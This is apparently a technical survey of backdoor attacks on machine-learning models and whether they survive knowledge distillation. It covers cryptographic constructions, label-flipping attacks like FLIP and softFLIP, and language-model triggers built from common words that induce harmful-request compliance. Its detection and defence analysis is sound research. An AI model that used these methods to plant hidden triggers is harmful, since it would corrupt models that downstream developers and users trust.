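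$$h(x)=\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

An honest trainer draws each vector $g_i$ from a normal distribution and each shift $b_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1, then trains only the output weights $w_i$. The attacker picks a secret vector $k$ and draws the $g_i$ from a distribution that looks normal, except that $\langle g_i,k\rangle$ is always very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to an input then shifts every cosine by an odd number of half turns, which flips its sign:

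$$\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x+k\rangle+b_i)\big)\approx-\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)$$

The whole sum changes sign, and so does the classification. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers, so a client who verified the data and every training step would still miss it. The client could prevent the attack by supplying the random numbers. The proof needs three assumptions:

- At least one of two standard problems about short vectors in lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) is hard even for quantum computers. Much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers already relies on such problems.
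- The honest algorithm really does leave the hidden layer random. Whether the backdoor would survive further training of that layer is an open question.
- Valid inputs are not too close to the decision boundary, because the sign flip is only approximate.

This backdoor is easy to copy because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to find $k$.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out a more serious weakness. Someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples even stronger than the planted ones, so the key gives its owner no real advantage.

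Their own construction applies to deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses $n$ input values to $m$. The attacker chooses the matrix so that it maps a secret vector $z$ almost to zero. Adding $z$ to any input then moves it far from the original but barely changes the output, so the attacker can make the altered input pass for the original but cannot choose an arbitrary output. Even a detector with unlimited computing power gains an advantage of at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range.

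*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) covers any training method by assuming that honest developers also obfuscate their models before release, perhaps to protect trade secrets. These developers use indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that no efficient test can determine which of two equivalent programs of the same size it came from. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this kind of obfuscation far from practical.

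| Construction | Honest models it imitates | Detectors that fail | Assumptions | Can an observer copy the trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Any | Efficient, queries only | One-way functions | No |
| Random Fourier features | One random hidden layer | Efficient, with all weights | Hard lattice problems, distance from the boundary | Yes |
| Obfuscated network | Any, if also obfuscated | Efficient, with all weights | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation | No |
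| Compressing first layer | Deep, with a fixed random first layer | Any, apart from a small advantage | None for hiding it; hard lattice problems for the value of the key | Yes |

None of the white-box rows covers ordinary trained networks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* extends the approach to pre-trained image classifiers with many layers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also targets modern networks, but by its own account does not prove full white-box undetectability. Such a proof would probably need a mathematical description of the weights that ordinary training produces, which nobody has.

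### Detecting the trigger instead of the backdoor

A defender who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor might still recognise a triggered input when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function $f$ from an agreed class.
2. Chance picks a trigger $x^{*}$ from that distribution.
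3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^{*}$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ on $x^{*}$, but on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^{*}$ with $x^{*}$, and has to say which.

The trigger must be random, because otherwise the attacker could make the two cases look identical. For example, $f$ could return 1 only on the trigger, and $f^{*}$ only on some other random input. In both cases the defender would almost always see a function that returns 1 on a single input, along with a different input.

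With unlimited computing power, the defender's success depends on the class's VC dimension $d$. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The best achievable chance of winning is

$$\max\Big(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\Big)$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The winning strategy is a form of distillation. The defender labels about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs with the suspect function, uses them to predict its answer on the given input, and repeats this many times with fresh inputs. Each sample has at most a one in five chance of including an input that the attacker altered. If most predictions disagree with the suspect function's actual answer, the defender rejects the input.

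When a class has VC dimension $d=1{,}000$ and the attacker changes one input in a million, each round uses about 200,000 examples, and the proof bounds the defender's error at roughly 1.5%. If the attacker changes one in 10,000, each round can use only about 2,000 examples and the bound guarantees nothing. Large neural networks have a very high VC dimension, so the guarantee covers only extremely rare triggers in them.

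This strategy also takes exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient version exists whenever the function class is efficiently learnable. Defence is sometimes easier than learning, as with decision trees on uniformly random inputs. A backdoor that affects very few of these inputs requires an unusually long path through the tree, so the defender only has to check the length of the path the given input takes.

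If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. The honest function in that proof has outputs that look random to anyone without its key. A student could not learn to predict them, so it would disagree with the teacher whether or not the teacher had a backdoor. The defence therefore fails without any student picking up the backdoor.

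Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for an AI system that cooperates only when it appears to be in training. They are wary of relying on distillation against such behaviour, since a similar learning process would have produced it.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Another option is to treat every model as if it had a backdoor. "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" (2022) proposed averaging a model's outputs over many noisy copies of the input. This works if the attacker's changes to the input are small compared with the noise, but an attacker who knows the noise level can make larger changes.

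*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removing a backdoor without detecting it to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. An attacker can defeat averaging by corrupting the model's answers everywhere near a chosen input, so the paper's defense queries the model far from that input.

Suppose the correct output is close to a linear function of $n$ features. To label a suspicious input $x^{*}$, the defender picks two random points that lie on a line with $x^{*}$, queries the model at both, and extrapolates linearly from the two outputs to $x^{*}$. Each point, taken alone, is distributed like an ordinary input. The attacker had to keep the model accurate on most ordinary inputs, so both outputs are probably accurate. The defender repeats this and takes the median to filter out occasional bad estimates. This requires no labelled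 data, but errors can grow by a factor proportional to $n$.

Similar results have been proved for polynomials and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. The guarantees assume nothing about the suspect model beyond its accuracy, which the defender can test. But they also assume that the correct answers have a simple structure, and there is no obvious reason to expect this in image recognition or language.

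### What a student would learn from such a teacher

These defences work by querying the model on other inputs instead of relying on its output for the suspicious one. A developer who distils a teacher also queries it on other inputs, though usually without intending this as a defence. The following argument is an inference from the signature construction, not a theorem stated in the 2022 paper.

Let $h$ be a clean teacher and $\tilde h$ a backdoored teacher, which is the same model with the signature check added. A developer without the signing key chooses a transfer set, runs the teacher on it and trains a student $S$ on the outputs. Suppose the developer does this once with each teacher, making the same random choices both times.

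- The teachers agree on every input without a valid signature. If $h$ outputs probabilities, they agree on those too, because $\tilde h$ passes them on unchanged.
- The two runs are therefore identical until the developer submits an input with a valid signature.
- If this happened with more than negligible probability, the developer's procedure would be an efficient way to forge signatures, which contradicts the security of the scheme.

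It follows that

$$\Pr[S(h)\neq S(\tilde h)]\le \mathrm{negl}(n)$$

The clean teacher's student and the backdoored teacher's student almost certainly have exactly the same weights. The first does not depend on the signing key, so the second has no backdoor that even the attacker could trigger. The argument holds for any efficient way of choosing inputs, so it would also cover on-policy distillation, where the student writes them.

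If the simpler version uses 64 secret bits and the developer chooses a million inputs without knowing those bits, the chance that any of these inputs passes the check is at most about one in 18 trillion.

Hinton and colleagues' student could learn about threes it had never seen because the teacher's answers contained information about them, but here the teacher's answers on ordinary inputs contain no information about the signing key.

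The argument covers only students trained on the teacher's outputs. A developer who fine-tunes the teacher, prunes it or starts the student from some of its layers may copy the signature check. The argument also doesn't cover students trained to match the teacher's internal activations, because the backdoored and clean teachers differ internally.

White-box undetectability alone would not justify the same conclusion. It does imply that nobody without the key can tell the two students apart, since otherwise training a student would be a way to detect the teacher's backdoor. But in the random-features construction, the teacher's ordinary outputs depend on weights that the attacker chose to fit the key. The proof does not rule out a student that responds when someone adds the key to an input. This seems unlikely if the student draws its own random features, but ruling it out would need a separate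 proof.

The bank could also distil from logged applications, including some whose signatures the company had sold. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) helps with this case by proving that if training on labelled examples installs a trigger rule in a model, that training is itself a way to learn the rule. A rule that no efficient algorithm can learn therefore cannot enter a model through labels alone.

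Kaneko tested two rules of the same form, each with a secret key, on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and a defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the key was easy, but both stayed at chance level when the key turned the rule into a hard cryptographic problem.

A student would therefore probably not learn to check signatures, even from signed examples. But a signature scheme only prevents forgery, and does not ensure that signed inputs look ordinary. If they look different, the student could learn to react to that difference instead, much as Sumit and colleagues' models refused after almost any short, odd string. People without the key could then trigger the student's backdoor.

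### Why a transferable backdoor must leave a trace

An attacker who wants a backdoor to pass to a student through the teacher's ordinary outputs has to give up some of this secrecy. The teacher influences the student only through its answers on the transfer set. If a clean and a backdoored teacher produce different students under otherwise identical training, those answers must have differed. This holds even if the backdoor is dormant in the teacher and active only in the student.

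De Muri and colleagues found that earlier language model backdoors mostly failed to transfer, which they attribute to triggers that rarely occur in ordinary text. They built a trigger from several tokens that are each common in the data a developer is likely to use. The teacher's answers to ordinary requests are then enough for the student to learn the backdoor.

A developer may still be unable to find that signal. The tests in the formal definition can use knowledge of how honest models behave, while a developer often has a single teacher and no clean copy of it. Small differences across thousands of answers could also add up during training without making any one answer look odd to a reviewer. An attacker therefore doesn't need cryptographic undetectability, as long as the developer doesn't recognise the traces.

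## How does an attack through a teacher differ from data poisoning?

In data poisoning, the attacker picks some of the training examples, and the victim then trains the model using a trusted process. In an attack through a teacher, the victim may pick every input, and the attacker controls only the function that labels them.

Let $D$ be the victim's honest examples, $P$ the attacker's examples, $U$ the transfer set and $h$ the teacher. With $\ell$ again as the loss on a single example, the two students minimise

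$$\text{Poisoning:}\quad \sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ell\big(g_\theta(x),\,y\big)+\sum_{(x,y)\in P}\ell\big(g_\theta(x),\,y\big)$$

$$\text{Teacher:}\quad \sum_{x\in U}\ell\big(g_\theta(x),\,h(x)\big)$$

A data poisoner chooses the set $P$, while an attacker who owns the teacher chooses the function $h$. When Turner and colleagues poisoned 75 of 50,000 images, their attacker determined only 75 terms of the sum. An attacker who owns the teacher determines the target in all 50,000. But the victim will probably test the teacher before using it, so the attacker has to keep each change small enough that the teacher still answers ordinary inputs well. A poisoner can make larger changes, but only to a few terms.

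In practice, the split is not always this strict. The victim may also train on human labels, which the attacker does not control. In on-policy distillation, $h$ also receives the student's partial responses, so nobody chooses all of its inputs in advance.

An attacker who publishes a teacher knows everything about it but very little about how others will distil from it. *BackWeak* (Wang and Zhao, 2025) assumes that the attacker cannot know who will download the model, which images they will distil on, or which student architecture, loss and temperature they will use. It assumes only that the attacker's images and the downloader's come from a similar source. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides control in the same way, with an attacker who controls all of the teacher's training and none of the distillation.

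### What an inspector would see

Some attacks on distillation do not need a malicious teacher. The evidence an attack leaves in the data depends on who supplied the inputs and who supplied the labels.

| Case | Who supplies the inputs | Who supplies the labels | What an inspector of the transfer set would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious teacher, clean inputs | The victim | The attacker's teacher | Ordinary inputs, with answers that look right one at a time |
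| Malicious teacher, some triggered inputs | The victim, with a few inputs that contain the trigger | The attacker's teacher | A few inputs with an odd feature or an uncommon word; the target behaviour beside them, if the victim stores the answers |
| Clean teacher, poisoned inputs | The victim and the attacker | An honest teacher that the inputs fool | Inputs that look like one thing and carry the label of another, often with a repeated pattern |
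| Corrupted labels, no malicious teacher | The victim | Annotators, some of them malicious | Ordinary inputs, a small share of them with wrong labels |

When a malicious teacher answers clean inputs, inspecting the inputs won't reveal the attack, so a defender has to inspect the teacher's outputs. These are readable text in sequence distillation, but in logit distillation they are long lists of probabilities, which hardly anyone would check by eye.

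*On-policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) considers a malicious teacher and a transfer set in which a few prompts contain the trigger. The prompts could get there if the teacher's publisher also supplied the transfer set. The trigger is an uncommon but natural word, used where it makes sense. With sequence distillation, someone inspecting the transfer set might find a harmful answer next to each of these prompts. The students in this paper learn on-policy, so their transfer set contains only prompts. The malicious answers appear only in the data that the attacker used to train the teacher.

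A clean teacher normally protects the student against poisoned examples. If someone adds a trigger to a picture of a deer and labels it "frog", the teacher still classifies it as a deer, which pushes the student towards the correct label. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that avoids this by altering the picture until the teacher classifies it as a frog. The attacker then adds the trigger and keeps the picture only if the teacher still classifies it as a frog. Ma and colleagues argue that simple label checks and filtering with the teacher may miss such images. Filtering with the teacher plausibly would, because the teacher's output matches the false label, but a person would still see a deer labelled "frog", with the same white square in the corner as all the other poisoned pictures.

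Without a malicious teacher, the false labels come through ordinary outsourced labelling, so the images are strictly a training set rather than a transfer set. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* describes an attacker who finds a feature that some training images already have and gives those images a false label, so that the feature serves as the trigger. An inspector who noticed that all the wrong labels were on images with that feature could work out the trigger.

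### How labels alone can plant a backdoor

A teacher is in effect an annotator who labels every training example. In *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) connected data poisoning with attacks through a teacher by studying two attacks that cover both annotators and teachers. They asked whether an attacker who can change only labels can install a trigger that appears in none of the training images.

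Their first attack, FLIP, is meant for crowd workers, who label other people's images for small fees. In the main experiments, the attacker wants a classifier to mistake trucks with the trigger for deer. Ideally, the attacker would search for the labels that give the best mixture of attack success and clean accuracy once the victim has trained on them. That would require working backwards through the victim's whole training run for every candidate set of labels, which takes far too much computation. FLIP instead imitates a model that already has the backdoor:

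1. The attacker trains an "expert" on ordinary poisoned data, including images with the trigger, and records its weights $\theta_k$ at many points during training.
2. Starting from one of these points, the attacker computes two possible next steps. The expert's own batch, with poisoned images, leads to $\theta_{k+1}$. Clean versions of the same images with adjustable soft labels lead to $\phi_{k+1}$. The attacker adjusts the labels to bring the two results closer together, and repeats this from other recorded points.
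3. Crowd workers have to return one class per image. The attacker therefore picks the images whose soft labels most strongly favour a wrong class, and gives them that class.

The quantity that the attacker reduces in the second step is

$$\frac{\|\theta_{k+1}-\phi_{k+1}\|^2}{\|\theta_{k+1}-\theta_k\|^2}$$

If it were zero at every step, the victim's model would end up with exactly the expert's weights, and therefore the backdoor, without training on the trigger.

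Labels have this power because they control how strongly each image pushes on the weights, and in which direction. Let $J(x)$ contain the derivatives of the network's logits with respect to its weights, let $s(x)$ be its current probabilities and let $\tilde y$ be the label. For the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient on one image is

$$J(x)^{\top}\big(s(x)-\tilde y\big)$$

The image and the current weights fix $J(x)$, and the label appears only in the bracket. So the attacker can change how much each existing direction counts but cannot create new ones. A batch of 256 images with ten classes gives the attacker 2,304 numbers to adjust. The smaller of the two ResNet image classifiers that Jha and colleagues used has about half a million weights, so the attacker can only approximately match the expert's gradients. Even so, after about 200 batches, the gradients from their labels stopped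 resembling honest ones and began to resemble the expert's.

The table shows how often that smaller network, ResNet-32, classified truck images containing the trigger as deer after the victim trained it on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. Each figure is an average over ten runs.

| Labels flipped | Share of all labels | Faint wave over the image | Patches in the four corners | Three changed pixels |
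|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.3% | 12.4% | 28.4% | 3.3% |
| 300 | 0.6% | 54.9% | 95.3% | 6.0% |
| 500 | 1% | 87.2% | 99.6% | 10.8% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 99.4% | 99.5% | 21.2% |
| 1,500 | 3% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 29.9% |

With the wave and 1,000 flipped labels, clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 90.7%. Jha and colleagues do not report how often the model mistook trucks without the trigger for deer, but the loss of accuracy gives a rough limit. One test image in ten is a truck, so even if every additional error were a truck mistaken for a deer, only about 17% of trucks would be affected. Most of the 99.4% must therefore come from the trigger.

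Careful selection of the labels matters. Changing 1,000 random trucks to "deer" gave a success rate of only 16.2%. Changing 5,000 raised it to 94.9%, but that is every truck in the CIFAR-10 training set. Clean accuracy dropped to 83.0%, so the model had presumably just learned to classify trucks as deer.

FLIP also works without much knowledge of the victim's model. Labels computed for ResNet-32 gave a 99.2% success rate on the larger ResNet-18, even though the victim also used a different training algorithm. FLIP was less effective against other architectures. With 1,000 flipped labels, the wave succeeded 48.0% of the time on VGG-19, an older and much larger design. With 1,500, it succeeded 40.2% of the time when the victim trained only the last layer of a pre-trained vision transformer.

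Knowing the victim's images matters much more. An attacker who knew 80% of them still reached 96.6% with 1,000 flipped labels, but one who knew 40% reached 62.5%, and one who knew 20% reached only 15.7%.

### Soft labels and distillation

Many researchers had regarded distillation on clean images as a defence against backdoors. Jha and colleagues first confirmed that it stops an ordinary attack. The trigger worked 99.8% of the time on a teacher trained on conventionally poisoned images, and 0.2% of the time on its student. The student classified 92.5% of clean images correctly, so it had learned the task without the backdoor. Lee and colleagues got the same result on ImageNet with four ordinary attacks, which succeeded at least 96% of the time on the teachers and less than 1% on the students.

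This fits the teacher objective, because an ordinary backdoored teacher gives nearly the same outputs as a clean one on the inputs in $U$. But a different set of labels for the same clean images might still transfer the backdoor.

softFLIP, the second attack, uses the same images and the same kind of trigger but different labels. It keeps the soft labels $q$ that FLIP finds in its second step and mixes them with the true labels $y$:

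$$\tilde y = \alpha\, y+(1-\alpha)\,q$$

A higher $\alpha$ moves the labels closer to the untampered ones and weakens the attack. The results below are for the wave trigger and ResNet-18, which reaches a clean accuracy of 94.1% when trained on untampered labels. For the last column, Jha and colleagues rounded the attacker's part $q$ to a single class.

| Weight of the true label, α | Clean accuracy with soft labels | Attack success with soft labels | Attack success with $q$ rounded |
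|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.0% | 98.7% | 95.2% |
| 0.4 | 93.1% | 96.0% | 89.7% |
| 0.6 | 93.3% | 95.6% | 90.0% |
| 0.8 | 93.7% | 86.1% | 57.3% |
| 0.9 | 93.9% | 33.6% | 3.9% |

Every label gives the correct class a probability of at least $\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.6$, an inspector who looked only at the most likely class would find all 50,000 labels correct, but the trigger works on the resulting student 95.6% of the time. Many small changes can evidently work better than 1,000 plainly false labels. FLIP with 1,000 flipped labels had a success rate of 81.2% on the same network, with a clean accuracy of 92.7%.

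The same figures also suggest how much protection a victim gets from adding trusted human labels. Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so

$$H(\tilde y,\,s)=\alpha\,H(y,\,s)+(1-\alpha)\,H(q,\,s)$$

Training on the mixed label is therefore the same as training at temperature 1 with weight $\alpha$ on true labels and weight $1-\alpha$ on a teacher's output $q$. Under this interpretation, the backdoor still works 86.1% of the time when true labels have 80% of the weight. At 90%, it mostly fails on this network but still works every time on the smaller ResNet-32 with patches in the corners.

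The last column shows what soft labels add beyond the choice of a class. At $\alpha=0.8$, they raise the success rate from 57.3% to 86.1%. On ResNet-32 with the same trigger and $\alpha$, the success rate was 99.0% with or without soft labels, so they aren't always needed.

softFLIP falls short of a full attack through a teacher, however. Jha and colleagues computed a separate label for each image in a training set that the attacker knew. They did not build a network that would give equally effective labels to images it had never seen. Their attack fits a labelling service that receives the images first and has time to work on them. Someone who publishes a model's weights has to settle on $h$ before the victim chooses $U$.

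### What changes in practice

The attacker therefore has to guess the inputs, or at least what they have in common. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2023) write in *INK* that a backdoor can pass through clean data only if the trigger already occurs in the data the victim uses. A data poisoner doesn't have to guess, because the poisoned examples contain the trigger.

For language models, it may not be very hard to guess which data developers will use for distillation. De Muri and colleagues point out that developers tend to use a few well-known public collections of instructions, such as Alpaca for general requests and CodeAlpaca for programming. If a teacher specialises in mathematics, its publisher can expect people to distil it on mathematics problems. A publisher who offers a transfer set along with the model barely has to guess.

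Filtering is harder when every label comes from the attacker. Many defences against poisoning look for a minority of examples that differ from the rest. One such defence, SPECTRE, uses robust statistics to find outliers. It reduced FLIP's success rate with 1,000 flipped labels from 99.4% to 1.3%, while two simpler filters hardly helped. Jha and colleagues also recommend SPECTRE to people who distil shared models, but they cite only tests against FLIP, in which at most 3% of the labels were false. softFLIP can alter every label slightly, which leaves no clean majority for comparison. A second, unrelated teacher could provide clean labels to compare against, though two good models also disagree when neither has been attacked.

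Damage from a poisoned teacher may be easier to repair than damage from poisoned data. If the victim chose the inputs and they are clean, the victim can discard the teacher's answers, run a trusted teacher on the same inputs and train a new student. Someone with a poisoned dataset first has to find the poisoned examples or replace the whole collection. However, if a developer saves the poisoned teacher's answers and trains another student on them, that could plant the backdoor again long after the developer has stopped using the teacher.

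A single malicious teacher can also reach many students. A poisoned public dataset can affect anyone who trains on it too, but its flipped labels apply only to particular images. A teacher will label any input it receives, including inputs from datasets created after the attacker published it. These students may not all acquire the backdoor, because they may have learned from very different inputs.

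### How common is it to distil someone else's model?

The access that these attacks assume is easy to get. Anyone can upload a model to a public site, and De Muri and colleagues argue that the publisher of a capable model can reasonably expect others to distil it. A developer who has the weights can read all the teacher's probabilities, so logit distillation is possible. The attacker needs no access to the developer's computers or data.

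Distilling a model that someone else hosts is also common. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic objected to the unauthorised access and the copying of its model's abilities, but said that leading AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller ones.

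In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made a broader accusation in a joint advisory. It describes distillation as the core of the development strategy of six named companies, including Alibaba, but also calls it a legitimate technique in itself. China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations as groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry called distillation a common practice and said that some US companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models.

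The two governments disagree about what is permissible, but neither disputes that companies distil each other's models. The best independent evidence is a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). It found that distillation of American models had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industrial use. The practice isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors. It is less clear how much distillation has helped Chinese companies. A US official called it the main reason they had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor among several.

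The dispute shows that many developers train on answers from models they did not build and cannot inspect. It is not evidence that any of the models involved contains a backdoor. The owners of the American models are trying to prevent distillation, whereas an attacker with a poisoned teacher would welcome it.

Developers don't always use a teacher's answers unchanged. AsiaOne describes a project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a second OpenAI model, and trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. Alibaba's researchers refined and scored responses before training on them. Such steps might remove a weak signal from the teacher's wording. They would be less likely to stop a backdoor that affects which correct answer the teacher gives, because a quality filter would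 let every correct answer through.

The owner of a hosted teacher can also change its answers over time or vary them between customers, which the owner of a published one cannot do. The US agencies advise companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, and Anthropic says it is developing ways to make its models' output less useful for distillation without harming ordinary customers. Both measures are meant to protect the model's owner and do not involve triggers, but they would rely on the same kind of control over labels as an attack through a teacher. A developer who tests a hosted teacher from one account cannot be sure that another account gets the same answers.

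According to Anthropic, the companies it accused reached Claude through commercial services that resell access to several leading models. A reseller passes on both the questions and the answers, so a dishonest one could alter the answers. It would then control a student's labels without owning the teacher or changing the transfer set, and an inspection of the real teacher would not reveal the tampering.

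## When does a teacher's backdoor survive distillation on clean inputs?

If the transfer set is clean, a backdoor can reach the student only through the teacher's answers to ordinary inputs. A toy model is enough to show when this works. Suppose a teacher scores each input by

$$h(x) = x_1 + 5x_2$$

and answers "yes" if the score is positive. Here $x_1$ is the genuine evidence, either +1 or −1, and $x_2$ measures how strongly the trigger is present. When an attacker inserts the full trigger, $x_2=1$ and the score is at least 4, so the teacher says "yes" whatever the evidence.

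A student of the same form, $g(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, learns to match these scores. With squared error as the loss, the gradient for its second weight is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_2}\big(g(x)-h(x)\big)^2 = 2\,\big(g(x)-h(x)\big)\,x_2$$

If $x_2$ is 0 on every input in the transfer set, this gradient is always zero, so the student learns nothing about the trigger even though it learns to use $x_1$ perfectly.

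Now suppose that some ordinary inputs slightly resemble the trigger, with $x_2=0.1$. The last row of the table shows the attack, which the developer never sees.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Teacher's score | Probability of "yes" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | 1.0 | 73% | yes |
| +1 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 82% | yes |
| −1 | 0 | −1.0 | 27% | no |
| −1 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 38% | no |
| −1 | 1 | 4.0 | 98% | yes |

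The score rises by 0.5 whenever $x_2=0.1$, which reveals the weight of 5. But this rise never changes the sign of the score on clean inputs, so a student trained only on the labels gets no evidence of it. If $x_2=0.1$ is equally common among "yes" and "no" inputs, training on the labels even pulls $w_2$ towards zero.

A real teacher's outputs need not vary in proportion to the trigger. If they did not depend on $x_2$ below 0.5, they would reveal nothing about the backdoor on these inputs, and the outputs of a teacher with the signature backdoor reveal nothing either. softFLIP avoids this problem, but only by choosing a separate label for each image.

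### Why older backdoors disappear

De Muri and colleagues tested six existing backdoors in Llama 2 models, each designed to make the model comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present. They distilled each backdoored teacher into a clean Llama 2 chat model by training it to match the teacher's probabilities on Alpaca, then sent the students 300 harmful requests with and without the trigger.

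No student complied with more than 5.7% of the triggered requests. For five of the six backdoors this is weak evidence, because the teachers themselves complied with only 10% to 37%. The sixth is a much better test. Its teacher complied with 93.3% of triggered requests and its student with 2.0%, compared with 1.3% when the trigger was absent. (This teacher also complied with 12.7% of harmful requests without the trigger, so a careful developer might have rejected it anyway.)

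The triggers, chosen to be rare, appeared in at most about 1% of Alpaca's instructions, and some never appeared. This is close to the case where $x_2$ is always 0.

### A trigger made of common words

De Muri and colleagues' own backdoor, T-MTB, has a trigger of several common words that rarely occur together. The teacher shows the target behaviour when all the words are present. When only one is present, its answer looks normal, but it gives the target behaviour a slightly higher probability. Each common word is therefore like an $x_2$ of 0.1. The student learns from thousands of these small increases, and they add up when the whole trigger appears.

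The two target behaviours were complying with harmful requests and answering in French. The teacher was a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, and the student was a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion. In the results below, the attacker chose the trigger with only Alpaca in mind.

| Transfer set | Complies with harmful request: trigger | No trigger | Answers in French: trigger | No trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
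| Alpaca (general instructions) | 23.9% | 1.9% | 62.8% | 1.9% |
| ShareGPT (real conversations) | 7.8% | 2.2% | 13.4% | 3.5% |
| CodeAlpaca (programming) | 8.9% | 2.3% | 50.2% | 1.9% |
| OpenMathInstruct-2 (mathematics) | 24.0% | 15.8% | 10.6% | 0.2% |

The French backdoor clearly passes to students, including on data the attacker did not anticipate. De Muri and colleagues say the same of the backdoor for harmful requests, but the evidence is weaker. Students of a clean teacher complied with about 10% of harmful requests without any trigger, and with about 20% after distillation on mathematics. On ShareGPT and CodeAlpaca, the backdoored teacher's student complied slightly less often, even with the trigger present, than a clean teacher's student did without it. The trigger makes a difference mainly because the backdoored teacher, whose training included many refusals, made its students more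 cautious without the trigger, which would not help an attacker.

Choosing triggers for several datasets at once can help a backdoor survive distillation. When the attacker chose triggers for Alpaca, ShareGPT and CodeAlpaca together, a student distilled on ShareGPT complied with 59.9% of harmful requests containing a trigger and 6.4% of those without one. On Alpaca, however, success fell from 23.9% to 16.9%. These figures are best cases, because the researchers compared several ways of choosing trigger words and kept whichever worked best on students. More frequent words generally transferred better, but no selection method was best on every dataset.

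De Muri and colleagues tested this explanation directly by removing every Alpaca instruction that contained any of the trigger's words, then putting them back in stages. The backdoor transferred more strongly as more of these instructions were restored. Most of the effect came from instructions with exactly one of the words, probably because there are so many of them. For the trigger they list for Alpaca, each word occurs in roughly 3,800 to 5,400 instructions, and all three occur together in 128. So a clean transfer set, meaning one where nobody has planted anything, may still occasionally contain the full trigger.

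Results for other model families are mixed. The French backdoor passed from Llama 2 to Mistral, a model from a different company, with 68.6% success and 3.3% false triggers. When the same pair was tested on harmful requests, the student complied with 20.7% with the trigger and 21.1% without it, so it had become less safe in general but had no backdoor. A Qwen2.5 student complied with 63.3% of harmful requests with the trigger, but it also complied with 45.3% without the trigger.

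De Muri and colleagues, who presented the work at ICLR 2026, concluded that partial information about the dataset is often enough. That seems right for the French backdoor, but for harmful requests the attacker apparently needs to guess the dataset fairly well.

### Rehearsing the distillation

ADBA, an earlier attack on image classifiers from 2021, used a different method to create transferable backdoors. The attacker trains a stand-in student alongside the teacher. The stand-in learns from the teacher on clean images, as the victim's student later will, and the attacker adjusts the trigger until it also works on the stand-in. According to De Muri and colleagues, ADBA assumes that the attacker knows the exact data the student will train on.

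*Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) adapts this to text with an attack called ATBA. It targets classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter and see whether the trigger improves, but can't change a word by small amounts in the same way. ATBA therefore uses the stand-in's gradients to estimate which replacement words would work better.

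The candidate triggers are words that occur only in the training examples of the target class. ATBA drops the most obvious ones, such as "good" for positive reviews, because a defender would notice them. Cheng and colleagues report that over 80% of the backdoor's effect transfers. They assume that the victim uses the same dataset and the same type of architecture, which is more plausible because their attacker publishes a clean dataset along with the teacher.

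INK takes its trigger from statistics that natural images already have, so it needs no stand-in student.

A trigger that the attacker optimises until it fools a stand-in model may also fool models the attacker has had no influence on. Wang and Zhao tested this with their own implementation of ADBA. After ordinary logit distillation on CIFAR-10, the trigger worked on students of the backdoored teacher 92% to 96% of the time, and on students of a clean teacher 95% to 96% of the time. Shen and colleagues recommend measuring a backdoor by the difference between poisoned and clean models, and by that measure the backdoor contributed nothing.

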